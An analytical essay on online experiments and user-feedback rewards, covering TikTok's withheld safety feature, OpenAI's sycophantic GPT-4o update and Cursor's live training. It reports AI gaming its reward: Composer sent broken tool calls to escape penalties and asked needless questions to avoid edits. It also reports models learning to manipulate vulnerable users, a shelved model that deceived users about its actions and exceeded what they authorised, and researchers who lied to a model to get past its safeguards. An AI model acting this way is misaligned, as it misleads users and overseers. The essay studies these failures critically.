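In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row, because some kinds of video are harmful only in clusters. As Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* points out, the company didn't mention that it planned to withhold the change from millions of users to measure its effect on engagement.

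The main evidence is a confidential TikTok review from March 2023, which Bloomberg obtained and reported in August 2026. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that the company switched off the safeguard for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people at the time. The test was a holdback, not a bandit, and TikTok chose the group at random. Reports differ on whether it began in late 2021 or early 2022.

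TikTok assigned a 16-year-old boy from New York to that group on January 25, 2022, and he died by suicide on February 18. In the review, TikTok's staff wrote that the protection "did not take effect on this user by design". Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* cautions that this doesn't establish that TikTok caused his death. Nobody knows what he would have seen with the protection on. Nearly a tenth of the videos he saw in his last two weeks broke TikTok's own rules, so the company should have kept them from users in either group.

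The review attributed the size of the control group to "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on the number of daily active users and other core metrics. It recommended cutting the group to under 1% of users and shortening tests from as long as a year to seven days. Even 1%, the review noted, would be at least 1.8 million people, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*.

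The recommended change would affect users much more than it would affect the measurement. Withholding the protection from 15 million people for a year adds up to about 5.5 billion person-days without it, while withholding it from 1.8 million people for a week adds up to 12.6 million, less than a four-hundredth as many. If 60% of users open the app on a given day, a control group of 1.8 million would measure that share to within about 0.07 percentage points, and one of 15 million to within about 0.025. A year-long test can detect slow changes in people's habits that a week-long test can't, which is a reason to run a longer test but not to use such a large group.

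The split is also unusual for a new feature. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* contrasts it with Google's practice of trying a feature on a small group before expanding it. A company that gives a change to 90% of users at once probably expects it to work. The blog also says in TikTok's defence that engagement may have been only one of several considerations and that people with the new version probably still saw some of the same material.

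### What each side means by "less safe"

Letitia James, New York's attorney general, sued TikTok in 2024. On August 31, 2026, she filed an amended complaint that included the holdback, and a judge unsealed it on October 7. She alleges that TikTok gave the people in such tests an experience that was "less safe by design". Carville and Mekelburg report in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests "continued to receive the original experience". But TikTok denied that this made the platform less safe for them.

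Whether the holdback harmed the people in it depends largely on the comparison. They lost nothing relative to the month before the test, but they went without an existing protection that the other 90% of users had.

Conservative bandits have the same weakness. If the baseline policy is the old feed, keeping somebody on it counts as no loss, however much safer the new feed is. Regret compares each choice with the best available option, so it would count the difference, but only if the reward includes safety. A bandit rewarded for daily use would have moved people towards whichever feed brought them back more often, which could have been the old one.

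### The alleged placebo tests

James's complaint also describes A/B tests of Algo Refresh, a tool that TikTok introduced in March 2023 and promoted as a way to reset a user's recommendations. New York alleges that some people who tried it got a control that appeared to work but left their feeds unchanged. According to Biometric Update, the complaint lists more than 19,000 users in a placebo group before the launch, more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May. The same person may have been in more than one test. TikTok allegedly measured how long people stayed on the app and the effect on advertising revenue.

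Before the tests, a product manager for digital well-being objected that users might find them misleading. The manager wrote in an internal chat that the tool was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that", according to New York's complaint, as quoted in The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*. Another employee defended the method as common in product testing. TikTok says the allegations mischaracterise how Algo Refresh works and that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

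A placebo button, which does nothing, helps researchers separate the effect of the reset from two other influences. People who ask for a reset may be about to change their habits anyway, and pressing a button may affect how they feel about the app. But participants in a drug trial agree beforehand that they may receive a placebo. TikTok could have told users that the tool was being tested, or compared two versions that both worked, such as a shorter and a longer reset.

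If the allegations are true, far fewer people received the fake tool than went without the protection in the holdback. But everyone who received the fake tool had asked for help with their feed, and the app led them to believe they had gotten it. People who think a reset worked have less reason to try something else, such as closing the app or asking a parent, than people who know it failed.

### TikTok's reply and the court cases

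In a U.S. Senate letter dated August 19, 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok 13 questions about the holdback and requested the full internal review by September 1. The Slovenian news site 24ur reports in *Razkrili dokumente* that TikTok didn't hand over the document, citing ongoing court cases. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this, and TikTok hasn't published answers to the questions.

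No court appears to have decided whether the experiments were lawful. In May 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss the state's case, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *TikTok’s Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court* (2025), but James added the claims about the experiments more than a year later. The boy's parents sued TikTok in 2023, and a judge dismissed their case in 2025 under Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The parents' appeal was still pending in August 2026.

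Alabama settled a similar case in September 2026. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, writes that the state receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. She criticises such agreements because affected users have no real chance to examine or challenge them. A settlement also avoids a trial, which might have revealed more of the company's internal evidence. A Texas appeals court paused an upcoming trial on TikTok's safety claims, according to Brewer (2026), in *Texas Appeals Court Delays TikTok Safety Trial*, published on November 25. Two days earlier, Rhode Island had filed a new suit over features that allegedly encourage compulsive use and expose children to exploitation, according to The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518*.

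### Whether safeguards for individuals would work

One proposal is to exclude vulnerable people from experiments. A former leader of TikTok's trust and safety team, who hadn't known about the holdback when it ran, told Bloomberg that the company should have left minors out. Excluded people would get a protection at once if the experiment withholds it from some users, and would stay on the baseline if a bandit is trying new options.

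To exclude vulnerable people, the company must know who they are. Suppose 2% of a control group of 15 million are at special risk, and the company's software identifies 90% of them. The experiment would still include 30,000 people at special risk. Children may also give a false age. And if a company always excludes a group, it learns little about what works for that group, which may then get a worse service for years.

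Another proposal is to cap what each person can lose. If an app explores on 1% of visits, someone who opens it 50 times a day gets about 15 exploratory choices a month, while someone who opens it once a day usually gets none. A cap of three a month would mostly protect heavy users. Once a user reaches the cap, the system has to record a propensity of zero for the exploratory options, so the log will contain less information about heavy users.

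A cap on the number of trials doesn't limit the harm from any one of them, so it is better to also have a stopping rule for each person. A platform that can detect a harmful, repetitive feed could immediately give the protection to anyone in the control group whose feed starts to become one. Analysts could still compare everyone originally assigned to the two groups. The comparison would understate the protection's benefit, because some of the control group would have received it, but that seems acceptable in order to protect the people most likely to need it.

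The strictest proposal is never to withhold a known protection. It fits the TikTok case best, but its critics can fairly ask what makes a protection "known", since a company may call something a safety feature even if it doesn't work. Blackburn and Blumenthal's letter cites earlier disclosures that TikTok executives knew some of the company's safety tools were ineffective. A ban on every comparison would make such failures harder to find.

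A company can do much of this testing without withholding the new feed from anyone. It can run the old and new feeds on simulated accounts and count how often each recommends clusters of harmful videos. If the new feed clearly does better, the company can release it to everyone in stages over a few days while checking for faults. Curiosity about engagement would not be enough to justify keeping some people on the old feed longer. That would need a safety reason, such as evidence that the protection hides videos that help people in distress.

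### What data would settle the matter

The senators have asked for much of the missing evidence about TikTok. They ask when each experiment began and ended, how many minors were in each group, whether the company assessed the risk beforehand, and what it learned about how well the protection worked. They also ask whether TikTok has ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement.

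If the two groups saw almost the same amount of repetitive harmful content, withholding the protection probably did users little harm, although they still hadn't consented. If TikTok saw a large difference early and continued the test for months, that decision would be much harder to defend.

Averages wouldn't be enough to compare the old and new versions of the feed. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 users see two harmful videos a week on either version, and the other one sees 300 on the old version and 20 on the new. The average falls only from about 2.3 to 2.0, but one person in a thousand sees 280 fewer harmful videos each week. TikTok would need to publish the results for the most exposed users in each group, separately for adults and minors.

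Companies that log propensities, the probabilities with which a bandit chose each action, already have some of the records needed to check whether an average hides harm to particular people. They could add up how much exploration each person received and how much each group lost by it, and publish results for the worst-affected 1% of users alongside the average. The log won't include harms that nobody measured, but it can show whether losses keep falling on the same people.

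Serious but rare harms are the hardest to study. Suppose such a harm affects ten people in 100,000 each year, and a protection would prevent a tenth of the cases. If 1.8 million people went without the protection for a week, three or four would suffer the harm, which is far too few to reveal a difference. If 15 million people went without it for a year, the company should expect 1,500 cases instead of 1,350, and it could detect that difference. But to get this evidence, it would have to let about 150 people suffer serious harm that the protection would have prevented.

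## Whether the measured reward matches what users need

A conservative limit, or a safety gate based on the reward, misses any harm that the reward doesn't measure. How much this matters for chatbots and coding assistants depends on how well users' reactions reflect what they need.

Developers who train on live reactions argue that users are good judges, because someone who gets a bad answer complains, corrects it or leaves, which lowers the reward. Critics reply that people often reward whatever pleases them at the time, so a system that learns from their reactions may become less helpful as it gets better at pleasing them.

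Most of the evidence comes from a ChatGPT update and Cursor's coding models, neither of which used a bandit in the strict sense. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' past reactions and checked it with an A/B test. Cursor uses online reinforcement learning. A bandit that chose among reply styles would have the same mismatch between reward and user needs if its reward came from the same reactions.

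### How a flattering model got through OpenAI's checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

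Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on approval, the totals are

$$\text{candid} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The candid reply earns the higher reward as long as $w$ is below one-third. If two changes each added 0.2 to the weight, each would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would give flattery the higher reward. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have shifted the balance toward flattery.

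The update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Results were generally good, and no deployment test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | They weren't designed to catch excessive agreement |
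| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | The users who tried the model liked it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured some of the same reactions the training had used. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well in a test that counts them. A larger test wouldn't have helped, since it would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

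OpenAI chose to release a model that had scored well, even though its testers were uneasy about it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

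Users complained publicly almost at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and posted the encouraging answer. Users can explain what is wrong with a reply in a public complaint but not with a thumbs-down, and those who complained had also seen many examples from other users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

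### The part played by daily return

OpenAI cited "usage patterns" in its account without saying which ones mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. The winner was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, warned that HH validated people too readily and did too much to keep conversations going.

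Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that the episode was a simple training and evaluation error, not a sign that OpenAI wanted a flattering product. He reports that leading people who train model behaviour at several laboratories weren't thinking about user retention at all. He suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs-up clicks, and that its predictions were too easy to exploit.

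Lambert wrote in early May 2025, about six months before the Times investigation, and the two accounts are compatible. The people who trained the candidates may not have considered retention, while the people who chose among them may have looked at whether users came back each day. A company can make a chatbot more habit-forming without intending to. If it makes several versions and keeps the one that people return to most, it is optimising for return even if return was never a reward during training.

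How often users return is a reasonable measure for some products. A reader who comes back to a news site has usually found it worth reading, and MSN used sessions per user to check that its bandit's extra clicks weren't a short-lived effect. But someone who returns to a chatbot every few hours may be relying on it in place of other people.

The rollback didn't end the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March that was also sycophantic, because the company wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers. People inside the company credited the model with large increases in daily users.

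The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. HH, the April update, was live for only about four days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and a list of cases can't show how many would have happened anyway. The cases are better evidence about the risks of GPT-4o in general than about HH.

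### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch. It said it would block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised sycophancy tests before deployment, an opt-in early testing phase and clearer notice of small updates. In its first statement, it had said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

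The sycophancy tests have the best evidence. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

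These are the company's own figures, and training against a sycophancy score has the same problem as training on thumbs ratings: the model may learn to avoid whatever the score detects while flattering people in ways the score misses. Results from outside the company make this less worrying. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

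OpenAI has also published more about its smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of the default model and introduces an evaluation for emotional reliance. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives safety evaluations for another small update, including tests of its behaviour with teenagers.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says the reasons were that the model was deceptive about what it had done and acted beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI therefore did block a launch over behaviour, as it had promised, but few users would knowingly like a model that deceives them. The promise would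 be harder to keep if users loved a model that testers distrusted, as happened with HH.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to check. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It doesn't give a measure of long-term usefulness, and says OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

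When GPT-5 launched, a router chose which model answered each message, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and measured correctness. The router's task is close to a contextual bandit's, though OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether the router explores. Training on correctness gives some protection against the router learning only to please users, at least on questions that have a right answer.

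### Cursor's reward for a suggestion

Code seems a better case for learning from users, because a programmer can often see whether a suggestion works. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. For each request, it can show a suggestion, which the user accepts or rejects, or show nothing.

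In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it beats silence only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones.

Cursor needs new user reactions after each update because its training method works properly only on suggestions from the current model. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28% in relative terms. If programmers had accepted 200 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 202 of 790 and see about a quarter fewer unwanted ones.

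That is an improvement for someone who finds bad suggestions distracting. But acceptance only shows that the code looked right when it appeared, so it doesn't reflect faults that emerge later.

### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process as it stood in March 2026. In each cycle:

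1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights.
3. It runs the new version through a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

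A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Each version must pass evaluations before release, but these can only catch the failures they test for. Cursor also A/B tested Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor selects the model.

| Measure | Change | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
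| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Users who give up without complaining |
| Latency, the wait for a reply | −10.3% | Whether the reply is correct |

If these are relative changes, and 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% would persist now. A 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to 9.7%. Such gains are small for one person but worthwhile across a large product. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the margins of error or the length of the tests, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller gains are. The first two measures are also close to the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are weaker evidence than an outside review of the code would be.

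Most training for coding models takes place in simulations. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in environments that imitate Cursor sessions, where the model attempts each problem several times and Cursor adjusts the model according to the quality of its solutions. Because the sessions are simulated, no user receives the bad attempts. Jackson and colleagues turned to live training because simulations can reproduce a computer very accurately but not a user.

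### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training produced two failures that raised Composer's reward without helping users. The first involved the tools Composer often has to use, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool request. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

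Suppose a success receives a reward of 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt receives $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while a broken request receives 0. Breaking the request therefore gives a higher average reward whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by including broken requests as negative examples. If each one receives −1, the honest attempt again has the higher average reward.

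The other failure was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Tab's training uses the same incentive on purpose, because silence is better than a suggestion that will probably be wrong. For Composer, a question is sometimes right and sometimes a way to avoid the work, and the reward didn't distinguish between the two. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

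*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a production chatbot often skipped the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Suppose 10% of users click thumbs-up when the chatbot answers at once, and 15% do when it asks a question first, but all of those 15% click on the answer that follows the question. If the system scores each reply separately, the question gets a reward of 0 and the immediate answer gets 0.10, even though asking first satisfies more users.

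### When users expose a failure

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward. But they argue that people trying to get work done are less likely than a benchmark to let an exploit pass, and that each attempted exploit becomes something like a bug report.

Their own examples only partly support this. Cursor's staff caught the needless questions when monitoring showed that the editing rate had dropped. That data came from users' reactions, but so did the reward that had encouraged the questions. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls. In both cases, engineers had to notice the fault and rewrite the reward.

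The claim is most convincing when a failure annoys users quickly and visibly. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a third unnecessary question is likely to object within minutes. Flattery is different because users may enjoy it. Users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, but mainly through public complaints, after their clicks in the A/B test had favoured it.

Some failures appear only after the user has reacted. Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw might go unnoticed for two weeks. By then Cursor could have released 67 newer versions, each trained partly on data that counted flawed edits as successes. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. This should help with faults that users can see when they judge the result, but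 not with flaws that appear after they have accepted it.

People who dislike a system may also stop supplying data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions and found that some people who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with chatbots and used them only for practical tasks. If 700 of 1,000 people approve of a chatbot's conversation, and 100 of those who disapprove stop talking to it, measured approval rises from 70% to 78% even though the chatbot has not improved.

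Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than the user. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right in a quarrel with his sister, he may rate the reply highly, but his sister has no way to rate it.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Earlier research had tested a more extreme form of the critics' worry. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive when that earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while treating everyone else appropriately.

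Invented approval rates show why this pays, and why a limit on the average wouldn't stop it.

| Behaviour | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 95% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 95% | 60% | 60.7% |

A conservative limit would rule out the model that manipulates everyone but allow the one that targets vulnerable users, because the latter's overall approval is slightly above the honest model's. Reading a random sample of conversations may also miss the problem, since a sample from 100 users has a 13% chance of including nobody from the vulnerable group.

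The study used simulated users and models that are now old, so it can't show how often this happens in real products. It is still useful because it demonstrates that training can produce targeted harm without anyone asking for it.

Research from 2026 explains how a milder form can arise from ordinary training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training on a reward learned from people's preferences. In their account, what matters at first is whether replies that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. Let $p$ be the share of replies that endorse a mistaken belief before training, $\beta$ the strength of a small amount of training, and $\bar r$ the average learned reward of each kind of reply. In the standard model of such training, the share changes by about

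$$\Delta p \approx \beta\,p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\right).$$

If 30% of replies endorse the belief, $\beta$ is 1 and the gap in reward is 0.2, the share rises to about 34%. A small bias in the people who supplied the preferences can create such a gap. Shapira and colleagues propose an "agreement penalty", a deduction from the reward just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. The penalty would not remove sycophancy the model already had before this training, and a company would need a reliable way to recognise agreement to apply it.

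Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments that bear more directly on what users need. People who had used a sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were right and less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour, but more likely to say they would use the AI again. An A/B test that counted returning users would have scored the sycophantic version higher, even though it made people less willing to repair a relationship. The experiments show that users can be more likely to return to an AI that helps them less, but they don't establish lasting damage, because participants only stated their intentions and some may really have been right.

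*CharacterFlywheel* describes a company's models for predicting whether users would continue a conversation or click thumbs-up. The developers judged these models unsuitable for direct use as rewards in online reinforcement learning, even though their predictions agreed closely with the main preference model. One reason was that users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

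A measure can therefore track quality well in ordinary data and stop tracking it once a system trains on that measure. In ratings collected before training, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Once the system has trained on ratings enough, agreeing with people may be the easiest way left to get a thumbs-up.

### Who decides what users need

Defenders of user feedback can fairly question whether anyone else is better placed to judge what users need. Mint's report includes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt and helping him repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions connected with the model's retirement in February 2026. A company that overrides such preferences may remove something that helps people, and its own idea of their needs may be wrong or self-serving.

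These users' experience is a reason to measure benefits as carefully as harms. But the number of returning users isn't a good measure of either, because people the model helped and people who became dependent on it both come back.

### Measurements that would test the reward

A company could test whether its reward is a good substitute for what users need by comparing it with later outcomes. It could randomly assign consenting adults to a more agreeable or a more candid version of a chatbot for a month, with the option to leave, and then ask about their well-being, their relationships and the decisions they made with its help. If the version that got more thumbs-up clicks also led to better outcomes after a month, and repeated tests showed the same result, the defenders' case would be much stronger.

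OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did something close to this in a month-long study of 981 people, described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. A study of the same size that randomly assigned people to one of two versions would avoid this ambiguity, and could detect an average difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

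It would still miss rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a group of 981 would include fewer than one such person on average. To find these harms, a company has to search its full records and then have clinicians read a sample of conversations from people who seem to be at risk. Long conversations need particular attention. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested GPT-5 found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. Scores for single replies could easily miss the same patterns.

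The people who judge harm should also be independent of the reward. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Someone else could judge a sample of replies without knowing which version of the model wrote each one. The company could keep those judgements out of training, because otherwise the model may learn to satisfy the new judges too.

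Cursor could run an equivalent test by keeping a random group of users on a fixed version of Composer for a month and comparing its code with code from the constantly updated versions. Reviewers who didn't know which version wrote the code could count bugs, reversed changes and security flaws. The fixed group would miss a month of improvements, a small loss if the old version was already acceptable. If users kept more of the updated versions' edits but those versions produced more security flaws, Cursor would know that its reward had steered training away from what users need.

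OpenAI may already have some of the evidence about ChatGPT. On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The most useful records would compare the same versions of ChatGPT on sycophancy and retention, and show which version OpenAI chose when the one that retained more users was also more sycophantic.

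## Whether approval works and can keep pace

If clicks and ratings are a poor guide to what users need, somebody has to judge a system's options before users receive them. Critics doubt that this prior approval works, for two reasons. Reviewers may approve the wrong thing, because the plan they read differs from what users later receive. The system may also change faster than people can review it. For example, a new version of Cursor's coding model can come out every five hours.

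A university experiment on Reddit is a good test of whether approval by reviewers works, because an ethics committee saw the plan in advance. The doubt about whether approval can keep pace has become more serious now that language models can write the options a bandit tries.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the team posted more than 1,700 comments from over a dozen accounts. On some accounts, the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes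 the team's draft paper, which describes how a second language model inferred people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The model that wrote the comments then used these guesses to tailor its replies.

This field experiment was meant to measure how well AI comments persuade people. It was not a bandit, because the team wasn't running an algorithm to raise a reward. *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) reports that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. That figure may not be reliable, since *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, criticises the study for lacking control measures.

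The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the users in late April.

### What the committee reviewed and what changed

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the plan in April 2024. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports the university's account that the project consisted of four studies and investigated whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". Only the Reddit study involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules.

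| | April 2024 | The experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Based on values, according to the moderators | Tailored to personal traits that a model had inferred |
| Forum rules | The committee advised full compliance | The team broke the ban on undisclosed AI comments |
| Participants | The committee advised telling them as much as possible | Nobody on the forum knew until it was over |
| Lead researcher | Employed by the university | Had left in September 2024, according to the university |

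Notebookcheck reports that, according to the moderators, the committee had authorised only values-based arguments, not personalised ones. Pursuit likewise says the researchers never sought approval for the change.

It is less clear whether the committee approved the study at all. The researchers said it had, and the university at first stood by the approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A university spokesperson later said the committee had only made recommendations, which were "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The committee's advisory role may reflect Swiss law, since studies of mental processes in healthy people generally fall outside the Human Research Act, according to the University of Zurich's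 review policy.

So the experiment only partly supports the claim that reviewers approve the wrong thing. The committee gave good advice about Reddit's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the team couldn't have followed that advice and still run its experiment. Review failed there because nobody had to obey the reviewers, just as OpenAI could release a model that its testers distrusted and TikTok could run a test that its product manager had opposed. If the moderators are right, the committee never had the chance to judge the personalised arguments that the team eventually used.

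The invented identities are a harder case because the public statements don't establish whether the plan mentioned them. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that if she had been on the committee, she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist. She would still have applied conditions much like the Common Rule's for waiving consent, including that the risk was low and no other method was available. She would also have required that the knowledge be worth the lack of consent and that participants be able to withdraw their data afterwards.

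She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils. That condition would probably have stopped the study without anyone having to predict what the AI would say. The check on other methods might have raised questions too, since the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. However, a test on a copy can't show whether a live person would change her mind.

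### A person read every comment

The researchers said they manually reviewed each comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. Reviewing every comment is about as strict as approval can be, and it was manageable at roughly 14 comments a day. Yet the review still passed comments claiming to be from a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

One explanation is that the reviewers needed the comments to run their own study. Another is that they were checking for harmful content, while much of the objection was to the lie about who was speaking. Reviewers who read comments one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across many of them. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Finding out that bots posted 1,700 polite comments can damage that trust, even though a single one may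 not.

The language model's safeguards didn't help either. Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals told New Scientist, as quoted in The Week, that the researchers had to lie to the model by claiming that participants had consented.

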